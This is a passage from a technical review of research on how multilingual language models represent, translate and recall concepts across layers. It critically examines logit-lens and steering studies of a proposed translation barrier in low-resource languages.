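If poor alignment causes errors, better alignment should reduce them. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They alternated between two kinds of training step. One was ordinary fine-tuning on a task, and the other pulled translations together at a middle layer. For a sentence $s$ and its translation $t$ in a batch $\mathcal{B}$, the alignment step minimises

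$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_s, h_t))}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{B}} \exp(\text{sim}(h_s, h_v))}$$

where each $h$ is the average hidden state over a sentence. The loss falls as the translation becomes more similar to the sentence than the other candidates are.

The main task was slot filling, in which a model picks out parts of a command, such as the time in a request to set an alarm. The models were trained on the task in five well-resourced languages and tested in 15 others. The alignment steps used sentence pairs between English and five of the 15 test languages (Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog). The control was the same fine-tuning without the alignment steps. Task scores run from 0 to 100. The last line for each model shows how often a sentence's translation can be identified among other sentences from the model's hidden states.

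| Model | Measure | Fine-tuning alone | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Score, 15 new languages | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| | Score, the five aligned languages | 51.7 | 55.5 |
| | Translations identified | 39.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Score, 15 new languages | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| | Score, the five aligned languages | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| | Translations identified | 20.9% | 20.5% |

Scores rose in both models, mostly in the aligned languages, but the gains didn't track measured alignment. Llama's overall score rose by 1.5 points as its alignment nearly doubled, while Qwen's rose by 1.8 with no improvement in alignment. Applying the loss to Llama's top layer worked about as well for slot filling (62.0) as applying it to the middle, even though it improved alignment mainly in the last layer. The gains may partly come from the extra text in weak languages. Training on the same sentence pairs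 without pulling them together would have tested that.

Translation gives a cleaner comparison because the alignment steps reused sentences from the task's own training data. Liu and Niehues tested Llama on Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian, none of which were in that data. On a quality score out of 100, alignment raised translation into English from 82.8 to 83.0 and translation out of English from 79.6 to 80.7. The gain was larger when the model wrote these languages than when it read them, the opposite of what one would expect if the main difficulty were getting other languages into the model's English-leaning middle layers. Qwen's translation quality did not improve in either direction.

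Neither task needs much reasoning. On a harder test, extracting names from longer passages in a fixed format, Llama's average score rose by only 0.5 points in new languages and fell by 1.0 point in the languages it had trained on.

### Transferring features from stronger languages

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, August 2026) does test reasoning. It suggests that models have the features they need to solve a problem in Korean or Swahili but activate them too weakly, which is similar to what Harrasse and colleagues saw in the Arabic sports task. Song and colleagues looked for problems that Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-7B solved in English but failed in the other language. They then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to find features that stood out only in the successful English traces. They discarded the most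 common half of these features, which mostly reflected general writing habits, and the rarest tenth.

While the model wrote its answer in the weaker language, they added the remaining features $f$ to the hidden state:

$$\Delta h = \alpha \sum_{f} \big(\bar{z}_f^{\text{en}} - \bar{z}_f^{\text{target}}\big)\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of a feature, $\bar{z}_f$ is its average strength in each language's correct traces, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. For Korean, 25 of the 28 chosen features were active in both languages, and the ones the researchers could interpret, such as quantity or requirement, were typically weaker in Korean. The models mostly kept writing in the target language, so the method doesn't work by switching them to English.

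Accuracy rose in every combination of model, test and language that the researchers report. On grade-school problems in Swahili, Gemma went from 75.6 to 79.2 per cent and Qwen from 15.2 to 19.6. Qwen scores 95.2 per cent on the same problems in English, so the method closed only 6 per cent of its gap between Swahili and English. The researchers left the states at the question's own tokens unchanged, so the method can't directly correct a misreading of the question, which Kang and colleagues blame for much of the language gap in reasoning models.

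The comparison with random features, which Song and colleagues ran only on Gemma and one set of 311 mathematics problems, is less encouraging:

| Accuracy on the mathematics set | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.23 | 49.20 | 48.23 |
| Chosen features | 49.20 | 52.41 | 51.77 |
| Random features | 47.80 | 46.84 | 52.30 |
| Chosen features, reversed push | 46.62 | 47.27 | 46.95 |

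In Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the chosen ones. In Thai, the gain over no steering was only three problems. Only Korean shows a clear advantage for the chosen features. Suppressing the chosen features while the model worked in English gives some further support. Suppressing those chosen for Korean lowered English accuracy from 56.91 to 50.16 per cent, while suppressing random features lowered it to 55.09. However, the researchers chose the features using right and wrong answers from the same benchmarks, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new problems.

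Song and colleagues repeated the transfer with Spanish instead of English as the stronger language, and accuracy again rose in all 20 combinations. Features from English did better in 14 of them, features from Spanish did better in two, and the two languages tied in four. But both models also solved more of these problems in English than in Spanish before the transfer. English could therefore be the better source because the models know it better, even if the weaker languages don't pass through English.

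## Can a model find the right concept and fail to express it?

If models lose answers at the output stage, the loss should be easiest to see in single-word translation, the task Bafna and colleagues used to test the translation barrier.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers began with 400 English words, divided equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They used Google Translate to find equivalents in 35 other languages, including synonyms and other senses, so every concept had a list of accepted words in each of 36 languages. The source words were in Spanish, Hindi or Telugu, each paired with all 36 target languages, for a total of 108 pairs. The instruction was always in English. For example, one prompt asked for a one-word translation of "gata", a female cat, from Spanish to Marathi.

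Both models, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1-Instruct, have 8 billion parameters. Their developers tuned both for Spanish and Hindi, but neither for eleven other target languages, including Telugu, Marathi, Swahili and Catalan.

Bafna and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last ten layers. The lens shows only the next token, but many words take several, so they read the top token of each layer at every step as the model generated its answer. After each step, they added the final layer's token to the prompt, as in normal generation. They then joined the tokens from each layer to form that layer's word.

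This procedure can produce words that mix languages. In one translation of the Hindi word for "animal" into Turkish, the reading five layers from the end was "동물lar", the Korean word for "animal" with the Turkish plural ending. By the second step, the prompt already contained the start of the model's Turkish answer, so the earlier layers were probably continuing that answer. The method is therefore likely to miss intermediate words that span several tokens, unless the final answer happens to begin the same way.

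Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, avoided this problem in their study of word translation. They fed in the correct tokens of a candidate word one at a time, added up the log probabilities at each layer and divided by the number of tokens. Words of any length can then be compared, but the score shows how probable a given word is, not which word the layer would have produced. The score can also be too high for long words, because their later tokens are often easy to predict from the first one.

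### Counting the lost answers

To measure how often a model finds a concept and then loses it, Bafna and colleagues compare the best intermediate layer with the last one. Let $O_i$ be the word read at layer $i$ and $L$ the last layer. The score $M(O_L)$ is 1 if the final word exactly matches an accepted word in the target language, and 0 otherwise. The score $M'(O_i)$ is 1 if an earlier layer's word matches an accepted word in any language except the source language. The translation loss for a source word $x$ is

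$$TL(x) = \max_{i<L} M'(O_i) - M(O_L)$$

It is 1 when the model had the concept and gave a wrong final answer. Adding up the losses over all words and dividing by $d_F$, the number of words with a wrong final answer, gives the share of failures that arise in translation:

$$TLP = \frac{\sum_x TL(x)}{d_F}$$

Suppose a model translates 100 words and gets 40 right. For 75 of the words, including those 40, the right concept appears at some earlier layer in some language. The right concept therefore appeared in 35 of the 60 failures, or 58 per cent. Bafna and colleagues attribute the other 42 per cent to a failure of task-solving, which here means understanding the source word.

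The formula slightly undercounts the lost answers. A word can be correct in the output without having appeared correct at any earlier layer. Its loss is then −1, which cancels a real loss elsewhere. If this happened with 3 of the 40 correct words, only 37 of the 75 early successes were for words that were also correct in the output. The other 38 were among the 60 failures, so the model had solved 63 per cent of the failures at an earlier layer.

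Of the correct final answers, 91.6 per cent in Llama-3.1 and 92.6 per cent in Aya-23 had appeared earlier in a language other than the target. About three in 40 had not, but for some of those the target-language word itself may have appeared before the last layer. Three in 40 is therefore a realistic but probably high estimate of the share of correct answers that had not appeared in any language before the last layer.

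### What the two models did

The table gives the share of failures that arose in translation, averaged over the 36 target languages.

| Source language | Aya-23 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Translation failures made up more than half of all failures for 65 per cent of the language pairs in Aya-23 and 78 per cent in Llama-3.1. The highest share that Bafna and colleagues mention is 91.1 per cent, for Spanish to Marathi in Llama-3.1. In Aya-23, the share for Spanish to Catalan was 82.3 per cent.

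Most of the exceptions have English as the target or Telugu as the source. When all such pairs are excluded, translation failures made up most of the errors in every remaining pair for Aya-23 and in 90 per cent of them for Llama-3.1. English is an exception as a target because many intermediate answers are already in English, so the last layers have little left to translate.

The results also varied with the target language, as the hypothesis predicts. Across target languages, Llama-3.1's final accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 to 29 percentage points, depending on the source, compared with only about 8 for its intermediate accuracy. The model found the concept about equally often whatever language it had to write, but how often it wrote the correct word depended heavily on the language.

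The pattern holds less well for Telugu. Aya-23 found the right concept for only 25.3 per cent of Telugu words on average, compared with 84.6 per cent of Spanish words and 76.1 per cent of Hindi words. Llama-3.1 did much better with Telugu, which surprised the researchers because its developers had tuned it for fewer languages than Aya-23. Some of the Telugu items may test reading the script more than vocabulary. The item for "cliff", for instance, is క్లిఫ్, the English word in Telugu letters.

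Bafna and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 on four language pairs. It found the concept about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version but wrote the right word more often, so the share of translation failures was lower, though still high. The larger size seems to have helped mostly with writing the word, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

### A large share does not mean a large barrier

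It is easy to misread the share as a measure of how badly a model writes a language. Let $s$ be the fraction of words whose concept the model finds, and $e$ the fraction of those that it also expresses correctly. If no word comes right only at the last layer, then

$$TLP = \frac{s(1-e)}{1-se}$$

Three invented cases show how the share behaves:

| Concept found ($s$) | Expressed, of those found ($e$) | Final accuracy | Share of failures in translation |
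|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 66% |
| 85% | 30% | 26% | 80% |
| 26% | 0% | 0% | 26% |

In the top row, the model writes the language well and understands nearly everything, so most of its few failures arise in translation. In the bottom row, it cannot write the language at all, but translation accounts for a low share of failures because the model found few concepts to lose. Aya-23's results from Telugu into Cebuano were close to the bottom row. Task-solving failed for 74 per cent of the words, and nearly all the concepts it did find were lost before the output.

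A count of pairs above 50 per cent therefore shows where errors arise, but not how many there are. Judging how serious the barrier is for a language also requires the intermediate and final accuracy.

### How the target language affects the middle layers

Aya-23's intermediate accuracy on Spanish words was 32.9 percentage points lower when the target language was Amharic than when it was English. For Hindi words, the gap between English and Japanese targets was 12 points, although Aya-23 is tuned for both. Bafna and colleagues call this dependence on the target language "entanglement" and conclude that models would still do worse in weaker languages even if the translation stage were perfect.

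Some of the gap may come from how multi-token words are read. When the target is English, the model outputs the first token of an English word, and the earlier layers can then complete it. When the target is Amharic, those layers receive Amharic fragments from the second token on, so a two-token English word can hardly appear intact. Repeating the comparison with concepts whose English names are single tokens would show how much of the entanglement is real.

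### The languages of the intermediate answers

The experiment also recorded the language of each correct intermediate answer, which bears on the English pivot. Bafna and colleagues counted these answers up to the fourth layer from the end, where the models usually begin to switch to the target language. English was the most common language, accounting for 30.7 per cent of the correct answers in Aya-23 and 48.5 per cent in Llama-3.1. But in both models, more than half were in other languages, mainly well-resourced ones.

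Some of the intermediate words are hard to explain by translation through English. In translation from Spanish to Uzbek, "piso" ("floor") appeared in Persian six layers from the end, and "lento" ("slow") appeared in Vietnamese three layers from the end. The mix of languages in the middle layers was similar for every target language. These results are consistent with a shared space that favours several well-represented languages, especially English.

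The percentages are less reliable. The reading method favours words that are single tokens, which helps English. But the lists of accepted words vary in length, from an average of 12.9 words per concept in Russian and Romanian to 7.5 in English and one in Chinese, so a Russian answer has more ways to match. Some words also belong to several languages. "Animal" is a word in English, French and Portuguese, so a match on it doesn't show which of these languages, if any, the model was working in.

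Bayazit and colleagues found that the plain logit lens shows more English than other methods do, so the true figures could be lower. When they instead compared hidden states with the typical states of each language, Aya-23's states resembled English more often than usual for a stretch of layers before the effect faded. In Apertus-8B, the states that no longer resembled the language of the prompt nearly always resembled a language other than English.

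Bayazit and colleagues' results rule out instruction tuning as a simple explanation for the English in the 2025 experiment. Both models in that experiment had been through this tuning, which often uses mostly English text and might have pulled their middle layers towards English. When Bayazit and colleagues compared several models before and after tuning, they found little systematic shift.

### Two hundred accepted words against two

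The intermediate score has many more chances to succeed than the final one. For a Spanish source word, it counts a match in any of 35 languages at any of the nine layers before the last. The lists for those languages add up to roughly 200 words per concept, including some with the same spelling. The final score counts only the word at the last layer, and if the target is Marathi, that word has to match a list of 2.3 words on average.

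The number of layers matters most when the favoured concept changes from one layer to the next. Suppose a word means "slow". One layer favours "slow", the next few favour "heavy", and the model writes the Marathi word for "heavy". The measure counts this as finding the right concept and failing to translate it, although "slow" was favoured at only one layer and the model correctly translated the concept that replaced it. A stricter test would require the right concept at several consecutive layers, or at the last layer before the switch to the target language.

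A correct answer that is missing from these short lists counts as a failure. Chang and Bafna (2025) call exact matching "unfairly strict", since a model may give another grammatical form of the right word or add a few words around it. Niyati Bafna is an author of both papers. *ChiKhaPo*, their word-translation benchmark for more than 2,700 languages, also accepts inflected forms and answers that contain the right word. But it accepts further synonyms only when the answer is in English, because the weaker languages have no suitable dictionary of synonyms, so its scoring is still stricter on the languages that models know least.

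In the 36-language experiment, the languages with the shortest lists of accepted words are mostly the low-resource ones, where translation failure seemed most severe. Catalan has 1.4 accepted words per concept, Swahili 1.7 and Tamil 1.9, while German has 9.8. The Greek results suggest that the lists affect measured accuracy. Aya-23 is tuned for Greek, yet its final accuracy in the language was low, and Greek has only 2.7 accepted words per concept. Two speakers checked the Polish and Turkish lists and judged them good, but both lists are long.

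In the invented example, the model had solved 38 of the 60 failures. If a speaker of the language accepted 10 of those 38 answers as correct, 50 failures would remain, and the model would have solved 28 of them, or 56 per cent. The share would drop below half only if at least 17 of the 38 answers were correct.

For Spanish to Marathi in Llama-3.1, about 91 of every 100 failures count as solved and 9 as unsolved. The solved share would fall below half only if more than 80 of those 91 answers were acceptable Marathi, which is hard to believe. False matches in the middle layers would lower the share faster, but more than 40 of the 91 would have to be false to bring it below half. The finding for Marathi should therefore hold under a fairer measure. Pairs just above 50 per cent might fall below it, so the 65 and 78 per cent figures are less certain than they look.

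### Copied words and overwritten ones

The intermediate score excludes the source language so that a model gets no credit for repeating its input. This safeguard fails when a word has the same spelling in two languages. For example, the test includes the concept "animal", which is spelled the same in Spanish and English. If a middle layer copies the Spanish word from the input, the copy matches the English list and counts as a solved concept.

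The study by Körner and colleagues suggests that copying is common in word translation. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, with half of the text in English, and tested it on 72 language pairs at 200 points during training. At their peak, copies of the source word or of one of the solved examples in the prompt made up more than half of the errors. The model also made partial copies, such as translating the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French as "irréparable", which begins with the same letters. In 4.4 per cent of the word pairs, the two words are identical, so a model can get these right by copying.

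Copying may partly explain why Spanish has the highest intermediate accuracy and the highest share of translation failures in both models. Hindi is a better guide because an exact copy could match only the few languages that share its script, such as Marathi and Nepali. Its average shares are lower, at 59.6 and 58.2 per cent, but translation failures are still the majority.

Another weakness is that the intermediate score also accepts words in the target language. If the right Marathi word appears two layers from the end and a wrong one then replaces it, the measure counts this as a translation failure, even though the model had already translated the word. Overwriting a correct translation in the last layers is also a late loss, but it is a different fault and might need a different remedy.

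The measure also counts both a wrong choice of language and a wrong choice of word as translation failures. Bafna and colleagues report that models answered in the requested language less often when it was low-resource or outside the models' tuning, but they warn that language-identification programs can easily misidentify the language of a single word.

### Does the model use the concept it shows?

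Bafna and colleagues read hidden states but did not change them, so the concept they found in the middle layers may be a by-product that the later layers don't use. If so, losing the concept would not explain a wrong answer in Marathi.

The logit lens can show a word at an earlier layer than the one where the model selects it. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) combined the lens with patching in Llama 3, copying a hidden state from a run translating into French to one translating into German. A patch at layer 17 raised the probability that the lens gave to the French word, but the patching experiments themselves indicated that the model selects the word at a later layer.

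Patching could show whether a model that fails in Marathi has found the right concept but can't express it. One would copy the middle-layer state from a failed Spanish-to-Marathi run, in which the right concept was visible, into a prompt that asks for French. If the model then gave the correct French word, the fault would lie in producing the Marathi. Dumas and colleagues ran similar patches, but they used common concepts and target languages that the models write fairly well.

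Körner and colleagues offer a different picture of what happens between the layers. For each layer $L$, they calculated how far the model prefers the translation to a copy of the source word:

$$m_L = \log p_L(w_{\text{target}}) - \log p_L(w_{\text{source}})$$

When $m_L$ rises from one layer to the next, that step favours translation, and when it falls, the step favours copying. A few layers strongly favoured copying, while most of the others slightly favoured translation, by a margin that grew towards the output and over training. Producing the right word in that model looks more like a competition between copying and translation across much of the network than a handover from one stage to the next. The model is small and its final accuracy was only 32.1 per cent, so larger models may work differently. Still, the result suggests that a model could have the right concept and know the word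 in the target language, yet fail because the layers favouring copying outweighed those favouring translation.

This model learned to copy well before it learned to translate. When it first translated words that share no tokens with their source, after about 11 billion tokens of training text, it could already repeat a given word with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Mistaken copies then became steadily rarer. In languages with little training text, a model may remain closer to the earlier state, with a strong tendency to copy and few translations learned. The study does not test this, because even its less common languages each supplied a sixteenth of the text.

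### From words to sentences

Bafna and colleagues concede that word translation leaves out most of what people mean by reasoning. They don't claim that the hypothesis holds for all tasks, and they invite evidence against it. Longer tasks may not involve a single concept to look for in the middle layers. A model might work out a whole sentence before expressing any of it, or it might solve and translate one fragment at a time.

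They give a few examples from sentence translation but don't count results. In one, the model translated a nervous French speaker's remark into Chinese. Five layers from the end, the reading was a mixture of Chinese, English and the Indonesian word for "enough", and by the last layer it was fluent Chinese. The mixtures follow the order of the Chinese sentence almost word for word. The reading method would produce that order anyway, because the prompt at each step contains the Chinese text written so far, so the order doesn't show that the model translates in fragments.

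Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, studied sentence translation on a larger scale, with 15 systems, 22 language pairs and 3,000 sentences for each pair. They did not look inside the models. Instead, they measured how much of a model's vocabulary a language uses:

$$TAR = \frac{\text{distinct tokens that occur in the language's text}}{\text{tokens in the vocabulary}}$$

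For Arabic in Qwen3-4B, the rate is 1.63 per cent, or 2,469 of 151,669 tokens. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low rates in nearly all the models, and translation quality dropped for language pairs that include them. Across models, the correlation between this rate and translation quality ranged from 0.32 to 0.72.

When a language has few tokens of its own, the model has to assemble each word from many small pieces. This makes the language harder to write, which would help explain a barrier at output, but the shortage also makes it harder to read, as Harrasse and colleagues found with Arabic. Khmer to English was one of the pairs with poor results, and because the model writes English in that pair, the difficulty must be largely in understanding the Khmer. Sentence translation thus seems to fail at input or output, depending on where the weaker language is.

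Comprehension and production can be tested separately without reading hidden states. Chang and Bafna use translation into English to test comprehension and translation out of English to test production. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) independently vary the languages of the instruction, the text to work on and the required response. They tested 20 models on all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese. The drop in performance depended on which role a language played as well as on how many of the three languages differed. All three are well-resourced, so the results are weak evidence about Marathi or Telugu. The same design could show how much performance a model loses in reading and how much in writing if a weak language were placed in each role in turn.

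### When the task requires reasoning

On mathematics problems, the evidence suggests that models fail more in understanding the question than in expressing the answer. *TAPO* (2026) took grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved in more than 90 per cent of attempts in English, gave them to the model in other languages and had it translate each one into English before solving it. The better the translation, the more often the model found the answer (a correlation of 0.58 over 100 runs). The paper concludes that weak understanding of the question is a primary bottleneck. Part of the correlation might arise because long or awkwardly worded problems are harder both to translate and to solve. But the answers are numbers, so few of the errors can arise at output.

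This is consistent with the word-translation results. The models had little trouble with a single Spanish word, but a mathematics problem contains dozens of words and conditions, and a model can misread any of them.

A gap at output reappears when the solution itself has to be in the user's language. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 70 competition problems in ten languages other than English, with 16 attempts at each. The model found the right answer at least once for 84.3 per cent of the problems, but it produced a complete and correct solution with visible reasoning in the requested language for only 17.9 per cent. In most of the languages, it reasoned in English.

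The cause here differs from that in Marathi word translation, because the model could write several of these languages but did not do so by default. After Li and colleagues trained it further on about 43,000 worked solutions in six languages, the share of problems with a complete solution in the right language rose from 35.7 to 84.6 per cent in the five languages other than English. This is strong evidence that the main obstacle was choosing the wrong language. Single-word tests would record both failures in the same way, but only the missing Marathi word requires the model to learn more of the language.

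## Are facts recalled correctly and then lost in the last layers?

Unlike a word-translation prompt, a factual question doesn't already contain the concept that the answer has to express. To name the capital of Canada, a model has to recognise the country, work out that it needs to give the capital, retrieve Ottawa from what it learned in training, and then write the name in the required language. Factual recall is therefore a better test of the two accounts, because the model can lose the answer in the middle of the network as well as at the end.

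Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Multilinguality* that Llama-2-7B answered a question in Chinese with 多伦多 (Toronto), although the English name "Ottawa" had ranked highest in the middle layers. The translation-barrier account predicts this pattern.

Still, a translation failure doesn't easily explain why a model would answer Toronto instead of Ottawa. A model that had already selected Ottawa and failed only to produce its Chinese name, 渥太华, might write "Ottawa" in Latin letters or get a character wrong. Answering with Toronto, Canada's largest city, suggests that the two cities were competing as answers, and this competition may have begun before the last layers.

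### How the wrong answer overtakes

Wang and colleagues raised this question using KLAR, a dataset they built from 2,619 facts in 17 languages. It covers 20 relations, such as a country's capital or a product's manufacturer. Every prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:", so the answer always comes last. They dropped relations with several right answers, such as which country borders another. They tested Llama-2-7B in 12 of the languages and the much smaller BLOOM-560M in seven. They scored whole answers because a wrong answer can begin with the correct token. When they asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on, it wrote 南美洲 (South America), which begins with the same token as the correct answer, 南极洲 (Antarctica).

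Researchers used the logit lens to track the rank of the right answer across layers, both in English and in the language of the question. When Llama-2 answered correctly, both versions began to rise in rank at around layer 12 of 32. At layer 28, the English version began to fall while the version in the question's language kept rising.

Earlier in the model, the hidden states for questions about different relations, such as Canada's capital and Spain's official language, became less similar from about layer 9. Those for questions about the capitals of two different countries stayed similar until layer 12. The model therefore seems to identify what is being asked before it retrieves the answer, and it does both in much the same way across languages.

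To study the failures, Wang and colleagues took facts that the model got right in English but wrong in another language. On average, the right answer rose through the middle layers as before, but a wrong answer in the target language overtook it in the last layers. They conclude that the transition to the target language is the main point of failure.

Because these curves are averages, they don't show how many errors follow the pattern. The paper's individual examples, in which the right English answer ranks first and is then overtaken, are all questions about capitals. The researchers also tracked the wrong answer only in the target language, not in English. If "Toronto" ranked just behind "Ottawa" in the middle layers of failed runs but far behind in successful ones, retrieval was already unreliable before the transition began.

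### A shortcut past the last layers

If the last layers do the damage, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a linear function that estimates the final hidden state $h_N$ from an earlier one, $h_n$:

$$f(h_n) = \beta W h_n + b \approx h_N$$

As in the Jacobian lens, the matrix $W$ averages the effect of small changes in the earlier state, here over correctly answered questions. The vector $b$ is the remaining offset, and $\beta$ corrects for $W$'s tendency to underestimate the change. Each language has its own shortcut, built from 25 correct answers per relation. In Llama-2, the shortcuts start at layer 30, so they bypass only the very end of the network.

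Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent in Llama-2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent in BLOOM. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tuned the settings for each language to maximise accuracy and tested on the whole dataset, including the facts they had used to build the shortcuts.

The results for English are a more serious problem for their interpretation. An English question needs no transition to another language, yet English improved too:

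| Model | Gain in English | Average gain in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |
| BLOOM-560M | 11.4 points | 7.9 points |

Most of the improvement therefore can't come from repairing translation. A function built only from correct answers may make any well-formed answer more likely. The best evidence for a language-related fault in the last layers comes from Japanese and Chinese, where Llama-2 gained about 7.5 points each, twice its gain in English.

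### Two points of failure

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, counted how often each kind of failure occurs. They used 477 facts in each of six languages, covering ten relations such as an object's colour or a country's main religion. The prompts were unfinished statements, such as "The main religion in Thailand is". They tested only one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers and is smaller than most models studied in this debate.

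In the five languages other than English, the model completed 21.3 per cent of the statements correctly. For the rest, Lu and colleagues checked whether the logit lens's top token at layer 21 was the correct English answer. In 78.3 per cent of these errors it was not, so the model had apparently failed to retrieve the fact. In the other 21.7 per cent it was, but the model still gave a wrong answer.

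The shares differ a good deal by language. This breakdown follows from the paper's results on its test set, with about 250 prompts per language:

| Language of the prompt | Right final answer | Right English answer at layer 21, then lost | Wrong, with no right English answer at layer 21 | Late losses as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2% | 18% | 80% | 18% |
| Japanese | 6% | 8% | 86% | 8% |
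| Korean | 10% | 11% | 78% | 13% |
| French | 46% | 15% | 39% | 28% |
| Spanish | 36% | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| English | 61% | 10% | 28% | 27% |

Late losses are a minority in every language, which favours the pivot account, in which most errors arise before the output stage. But the English row shows that neither column measures only language problems. The model lost 10 per cent of its answers late even when it had nothing to translate. It failed on another 28 per cent of the English prompts without having the right answer at layer 21, and it presumably never learned some of those facts. Missing knowledge must also explain some of the same failures in the other languages. Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by examining only facts that the model knew in English.

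The share of errors that count as late losses also depends on which layer one checks. It is 12 per cent at layer 20, between 22 and 25 per cent at layers 21 to 25, and 51 per cent at layer 26. The jump at layer 26 may be an artefact, because the scoring accepts any token that forms part of the right answer, and a fragment could match by chance.

The lens can also miss correct answers. For about a quarter of the statements that the model completed correctly, the lens showed no correct English answer at layer 21. If it misses the same proportion among the errors, the share of errors in which the model recalled the fact and then lost it in the late layers rises from 22 to about 29 per cent.

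In word translation, by contrast, most errors were late losses. But Bafna and colleagues counted the right concept if it appeared in almost any language at any of nine layers, while Lu and colleagues counted it only in one language at one layer. This difference in measurement explains part of the gap between the two results, though a task that requires retrieval should also produce more early failures.

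### Two vectors

Lu and colleagues then tried to repair each failure separately. They based their repair of the late failure on the same model's ability to translate 56.1 per cent of the answers when asked directly. At layer 21, they steered the model with a vector pointing from its average state on recall prompts to its average state on translation prompts. Among statements with the right English answer at layer 21, the share whose final answer was correct rose from 39.6 to 67.7 per cent, averaged over the five languages.

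At layer 16, the word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at the last position in 43.3 per cent of English prompts and 32.7 per cent of prompts in the other languages. Including five solved examples in the prompt raised the figure for the other languages. To correct this early failure, the researchers therefore averaged the layer-3 states from prompts with examples, doubled the result and added it to the states of prompts without examples.

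| Final accuracy (%) | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| All five | 20.1 | 31.5 | 39.4 | 41.2 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

The recall vector recovered more answers than the translation vector, and using both added less than two points to what the recall vector achieved alone. If each vector repaired a separate fault, their combined gain should be closer to the sum of their separate gains. The recall vector also made the model better at turning correct English answers into correct final answers, even though it acts at layer 3.

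The wording of the prompts may explain part of this overlap. In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the unfinished statement can also begin a question. 加拿大的官方语言是 means "Canada's official language is", but adding 什么 turns it into "What is Canada's official language?" Lu and colleagues report that the lens often showed nonsense such as "WHAT" before they added the translation vector, and a sensible answer such as "mammals" afterwards. The model may have been completing a question rather than failing to recall or translate. Either vector could help by steering the model toward an answer, which would fit the large gains in these three languages and the tiny ones in French.

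Another of their experiments gives better support for a shared recall mechanism. For each relation, they found the five attention heads most important for recall in English and switched them off. Accuracy fell on questions in other languages that the model had previously answered correctly, so those answers relied on the same heads. Switching off the heads made almost no difference on questions it had got wrong, which suggests that the model had not been using them there.

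The vectors worked less well as a practical remedy than putting five solved examples in the prompt, but better than having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. In one attempt at this translation method, the model mistook the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* for the cathedral and gave its original language as Latin.

### London without Londres

*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of late loss. The researchers asked OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mainly on English text, a question in Spanish whose answer was London. In the later layers "London" ranked high, but the Spanish name, "Londres", stayed low. The two names refer to the same city, unlike Ottawa and Toronto, so the model had recalled the right fact but failed to put it in Spanish.

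They then trained the model on multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. The model answered each question eight times in every language. It earned a point for each right answer, lost half a point for an answer that was not among the options, and got a bonus point if its answers in all 12 languages were right. The method compares attempts across languages, so the model learns most from facts that it answers inconsistently.

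After this training, "Londres" rose in the early layers and overtook "London" in the later ones. On KLAR, where the model has to write its own answer, accuracy rose from 24.6 to 33.0 per cent in the languages it had trained on and from 13.3 to 19.2 per cent in ten others. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions changed these scores by only +1.3 and −0.3 points.

The untrained model's most common failure was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. Most of the gain from training came from fewer of these, rather than from fixing cases like London. The next most common failure depended on the script. In Spanish and French, the model tended to give the right answer in English, while in languages such as Chinese it more often answered in the right language with the wrong fact. Training introduced nearly as many new errors where the right answer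 came out in English as it fixed.

Von Rad and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of neurons that respond most selectively to one language. After consistency training, the number selective for English rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while the number for Swahili fell from 337 to 232. The selected neurons also tended to be later in the network than before, especially those for Arabic and Japanese, although those for Latin-script languages moved earlier. Ordinary fine-tuning produced almost none of these changes.

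They interpret the shift as consistent with more sharing between languages. But their method always selects the same percentage of neurons, so it can't show whether specialisation has declined overall, and selecting more neurons for English leaves fewer places for other languages. They did not switch the neurons off to test whether the improvement depended on them, and they describe the evidence as correlational.

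### When the answers differ but neither is wrong

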